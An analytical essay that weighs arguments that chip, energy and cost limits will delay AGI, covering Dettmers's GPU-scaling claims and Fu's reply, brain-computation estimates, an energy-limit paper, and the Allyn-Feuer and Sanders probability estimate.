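| GPUs in the system | Launch | FLOP/s per dollar | Transistors per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | about 2017 | 5.5 × 10⁹ | 0.9 million |
| A100 | about 2020 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 million |
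| H100 | about 2023 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 million |

The claim of a 2018 peak is wrong if taken literally. Computing per dollar rose about eightfold in six years. The two later figures are doubled by the assumption that the chip can skip many of the numbers, and without that assumption the gain is about fourfold. Epoch AI's data show a further rise of 2.5 times between early 2023 and the end of 2025.

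Dettmers has a better case if he means that transistors stopped getting cheaper. A dollar bought no more transistors in 2023 than in 2020, so the gain between those years came from higher clock speeds and more arithmetic per transistor. Such improvements can't go on forever, but a series of one-time features can produce rapid growth for many years, and it is hard to know in advance which will be the last.

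He thinks it will be 4-bit arithmetic, and Rubin's advertised top speed is still for 4-bit numbers. But developers had barely begun to use the format when he wrote. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that a model with 405 billion parameters trains 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and that models run three times as fast at peak. Converting one model to 4 bits changed its scores on most tests by about 1%. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V4 was released with a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit parameters.

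Dettmers also wrote that the last generation of significant GPU improvements had essentially arrived. NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Blackwell Ultra and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, while using about 1.3 times the power. He had allowed for better memory, but not for such a large increase in arithmetic per watt. Whether buyers gain as much per dollar depends on Rubin's price.

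### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers within days. Fu has a commercial interest in the subject, because he also leads a team at the AI cloud company Together AI that writes low-level software for GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that running models often uses less than 10%. He also argued that existing models lag behind the hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and had barely begun to use the newest clusters, which have more than 100,000 GPUs.

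Fu and Dettmers continued the argument on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed how much moving data limits performance and Fu stressed how much performance better software could recover. Their points partly overlap. Chips generating text for a few users are idle mainly because they are waiting for memory, so the low figure for running models partly supports Dettmers. Training reuses data much more, so Fu's case is stronger there.

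The gain Fu describes is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double the useful computing, and 4-bit training might multiply it by another 1.9. The combined factor of 3.8 equals about seven months of growth in effective compute at the recent rate. Even the tenfold gain he expects from better software would equal only about a year of growth. He shows that Dettmers's deadline is too early, but hardware could still reach a limit later.

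His point about newer clusters hasn't been clearly tested. Models improved a great deal in 2026, but most of Anthropic's took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the improvement didn't depend on single enormous runs on the largest clusters.

### Progress through software

Kaplan's view that better algorithms produced most of the recent progress fits part of Dettmers's case. Dettmers warned that data centres could become a liability if research and software brought larger gains than scaling did. He also pointed out that Moonshot AI and Z.ai were using far fewer resources than the leading American companies to reach nearly the same performance.

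In another example, his own team, which had only 32 GPUs at first, developed a way to train coding agents that needs little compute. They told a model that correct code had a bug near some function, and used its attempts to fix the nonexistent bug as training data. Generating 7,000 such attempts for one software project took 19 GPU-days. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them did as well on that project as the larger model that had produced the data.

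But software progress counts against his larger conclusion. He expected further ideas to bring only small gains, yet algorithms have recently become an estimated three to six times as efficient each year. Even with these gains, the transformer could still be close to optimal, because developers can also improve the training data, the training method and the way a model works through a problem. Hardware hasn't become a liability yet either. Anthropic keeps buying more of it, and Moonshot reportedly expects longer gaps between its models if it loses its foreign chips.

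Dettmers accepts that AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that AI had generated over 95% of the text of his essay against AGI. He also argued that because GPUs are finite, even an agent that could do everything couldn't do everything at once, so people would still have to choose what it worked on. This argument is more modest and much easier to defend than his case against AGI, because it concerns how much work machines can do and sets no limit on how difficult that work can be.

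Dettmers's definition of AGI includes economically useful physical work, so an AI could do all intellectual work and still not qualify. This makes his forecast harder to refute. He argues that data from the physical world cost too much to collect, that specialised machines already do most factory work, and that many remaining jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. The robot results of 2026 fall well short of his standard. But a machine may be able to do a job that isn't worth automating, and the cost of robot training data is a different problem from the limits of chips.

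### His earlier forecasts

Dettmers had predicted insurmountable hardware limits at least twice before. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, argued that Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing left out most of what neurons do. In particular, the branches of a neuron's dendrites can produce their own spikes, which makes a single neuron resemble a small image-recognition network. His calculation multiplies:

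- 86 billion neurons
- 200 time steps a second
- 10,000 synapses per neuron, each considered over the last 5 time steps
- 250 dendritic branches per neuron, also considered over the last 5 time steps

The product is about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he considered a minimum because it leaves out the chemistry inside the cell. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people, was unlikely this century.

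Steven Byrnes went through the calculation term by term in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* (2021). Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate operation for every combination of the two, even though most synapses aren't on any given branch. A program could process the synapses first and then pass their combined effect along the branches, which removes a factor of about 250. It could also keep a running record of each neuron's state instead of revisiting 25 combinations of past time steps. Most synapses are inactive at any moment, which saves roughly another factor of ten.

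Altogether, Byrnes got a figure about 50,000 times lower than 10²¹ FLOP/s, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He offered this only as a reason to reject the higher figure, not as his own estimate of the brain's computing power. In December 2025 he added that he was more confident in the objection than ever.

In any case, hardware has already advanced further than his argument allowed. Only 11 years later, Colossus 2 exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s at its peak, although its chips might not be able to exchange data fast enough to simulate one brain at that speed.

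In a forum comment from about 2020, Dettmers went further and called AGI physically impossible on classical computers. He said chips would soon reach limits set by the size of atoms, heat removal, manufacturing errors, the speed of light and the slowness of large memories. He thought quantum computers might overcome these limits in 2035–2037, and that AGI would never arrive if they failed. The table compares his main predictions with what had happened by December 2026.

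| Prediction | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No singularity this century | 2015 | Not due |
| Chips reach hard limits within a couple of years, and models then improve little | about 2020 | Failed |
| At most about two more orders of magnitude of capability | about 2020 | Failed if measured by training: Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computing as GPT-3 |
| The industry switches to chips the size of a whole wafer | about 2020 | Failed: such chips exist, but GPUs and TPUs still do most of the work |
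| No more significant GPU generations | 2025 | Failed for performance per watt; too early to judge per dollar |
| No useful number format below 4 bits | 2025 | Held so far |
| Rack-level gains run out in 2026 or 2027 | 2025 | Not due |
| One or two more years of scaling | 2025 | Not due until December 2027 |

In his failed forecasts, Dettmers often identified a real obstacle but expected it to stop progress much sooner than it did. This record is a reason to doubt his latest deadline, but it doesn't prove that chips can improve indefinitely.

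### The electricity for a superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue from energy instead. They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they think it must do an equally complex amount of computation. If chips do that computation far less efficiently than cells, a superintelligence could need an impossible amount of power. Their equation is:

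Power = E × f × G × s

E is the power one brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times as much energy a computer needs for the same computation, G is the number of people the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

They get f from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates the tissue of a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so the same simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times too slowly. After correcting for speed, Stiefel and Coggan set f at 2.7 × 10¹³. (Their own figures give a value four times lower, since 2.7 gigawatts is 225 million times 12 watts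 and not 900 million, but this hardly matters to the result.)

To surpass all 8 billion people, the machine would then need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the sun's output. Surpassing one person would take about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Nearly all of this comes from f. If Carlsmith's central guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, a Rubin GPU at peak efficiency would do that much on 103 watts, which makes f about 8.6. The table shows the effect, with E and s unchanged. Its third row comes from a preprint of the same paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, which counted only the 1% of people who plan and coordinate society, for a tenth of their time.

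| Efficiency factor f | People to match | Power needed | Compared with US capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ (published paper) | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W | 6.5 trillion times |
| 2.7 × 10¹³ (published paper) | 1 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 800 times |
| 2.7 × 10¹⁴ (preprint) | 8 million | 7.8 × 10²² W | 65 billion times |
| 8.6 (Carlsmith and Rubin) | 8 billion | 2.5 × 10¹² W | twice |
| 8.6 (Carlsmith and Rubin) | 8 million | 2.5 × 10⁹ W | 0.2% |
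| 8.6 (Carlsmith and Rubin) | 1 | 310 W | negligible |

The figures in the last three rows are optimistic because real chips run below their peak performance. Those figures would also be 100 times higher at the top of Carlsmith's range. Even so, energy remains a serious obstacle only if a superintelligence has to match the combined computing of everyone alive. That requirement is strange because much of what 8 billion brains do is duplicated or devoted to seeing and moving.

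Tasks that AI can already do are also evidence against the high value of f. A physicist's brain, running at 12 watts, uses 96 watt-hours in eight hours. Multiplying that by 2.7 × 10¹³ gives as much energy as all US power plants together could produce in 90 days. GPT-6 Astra used roughly 85 watt-hours each to solve physics problems that would take a physicist about eight hours, so it didn't need to do everything a detailed simulation of a physicist would do.

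Stiefel and Coggan would probably answer that solving such problems isn't intelligence as they define it. They exclude success in limited domains and "shortcuts" through clever programming, and wrote in 2023 that even building a footpath took more computation than any AI system could manage. But if every completed task counts as limited, the theory is almost impossible to test until a machine can do everything. Their conclusion that superintelligence is unlikely in the foreseeable future hasn't been proved wrong, since it has no date and nobody has built a superintelligence, but the calculation behind it gives little reason to believe it.

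The preprint *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) derives limits on data movement, memory bandwidth and energy. The limits apply only to emulating a whole brain on conventional chips and do not rule out other routes to AGI.

### Less than 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders make a more careful argument. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who has a doctorate in semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45%. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that is widely used and can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour.

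Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the chances of ten events, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones happen. They give 60% for finding the algorithms, 40% for training AI faster than people learn, 16% for running it cheaply enough, 60% for good robots and 46% for building enough chips and power plants. The other five cover regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics and economic depression. The product is 0.4%.

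The 16% is their main hardware estimate. They start from earlier estimates of the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, then multiply them by 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, and by another 100 because a neuron also computes when it does not fire. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. An H100 supplied about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour, so matching a brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

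Electricity would be a problem even if the chips were free. At the upper figure, one AGI would need a million H100s, which would draw about a gigawatt and use about $100,000 of electricity an hour. A hundred million such AGIs would use power on the scale of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the amount of computing AGI might need into ten ranges, from less than a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing to more than ten thousand times as much, and treat each range as equally likely. They then combine these ranges with their forecast for chips. The table reproduces their result and shows how it changes if only the estimate of the brain's computing is changed back to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

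| Computing per dollar by 2043, compared with 2023 | Probability | Chance of beating $25 an hour (brain at 10²⁰–10²¹) | Chance of beating $25 an hour (brain at 10¹⁵–10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no better | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 times | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 100 times | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 30% | 80% |
| 10,000 times or more | 2% | 40% | 90% |
| **Weighted average** | | **16%** | **66%** |

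The choice of estimate for the brain therefore changes the chance of cheap AGI about fourfold. This calculation also counts combinations that cost almost exactly $25 an hour as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the original 16% to about 26%.

Using 66% instead of 16% changes the final estimate less, raising the chance of transformative AGI from 0.4% to 1.6%. Even if cheap computing and enough chips were both certain, the chance would be only 5.4%. Much of the pessimism comes from the number of separate conditions, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. Halving the chance of failure at every step raises the estimate from 0.4% to 12%, so small biases in the same direction at each step would have a large effect.

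The end date of their forecast is still 16 years away, but parts of it look too pessimistic. They thought computing per dollar would most likely improve 10- to 100-fold in about 15 years, roughly continuing the 27% a year they measured, which would give 38-fold. The recent rate has been about 50% a year, which would give more than 400-fold over the same period. They were right, though, that better chips alone wouldn't close a gap of five orders of magnitude soon.

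They were also almost certain that cheap AGI, if it came, would need far less computing than their figure for the brain. That judgement looks right so far. Astra's physics answers cost $2.33 for about eight hours of expert work, or 29 cents per human hour. At their price, 29 cents would have rented an H100 for seven minutes, enough for about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A brain that did 10²⁰ FLOP/s would perform that many in 4 milliseconds. Work like this already meets their cost condition, but they require nearly all work to meet it.

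Their 40% estimate for fast training is based on the idea that people learn most skills one experience at a time. An AI chef that has to taste each soufflé before improving the next can't learn much faster than a human one. Models have avoided this limit in coding and physics by learning from huge amounts of text and from many attempts in parallel, but physical skills are harder to practise that way.

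Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as their main warning about how long reliability takes. They noted that Waymo still hadn't matched human drivers after 14 years, though they said commercial success this decade wouldn't surprise them. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. However, Waymo had to pause driverless freeway rides in November 2026 after several cars entered a construction closure. Safe rides also don't show that a robotaxi costs less than a human driver.

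### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects hardware to hold AI back much less. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

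Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is more direct evidence than a figure for the brain's FLOP/s, but it covers only that company, and a shortage of chips for experiments could reduce the speedup as AI does more of the work. The forecast also changed a lot in a single update, so it could change back.

The group could be right about AI researchers without proving Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrong. An AI that replaced the best researchers would not need a robot body, and a company might pay far more than $25 an hour for it. If its arrival in 2027 made the first two of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten events certain (the algorithms and the fast training), their remaining estimates would still give only a 1.7% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. If the AI were also cheap to run, the chance would be 10%, and most of the remaining doubt would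 be about robots, factories, regulation and war.
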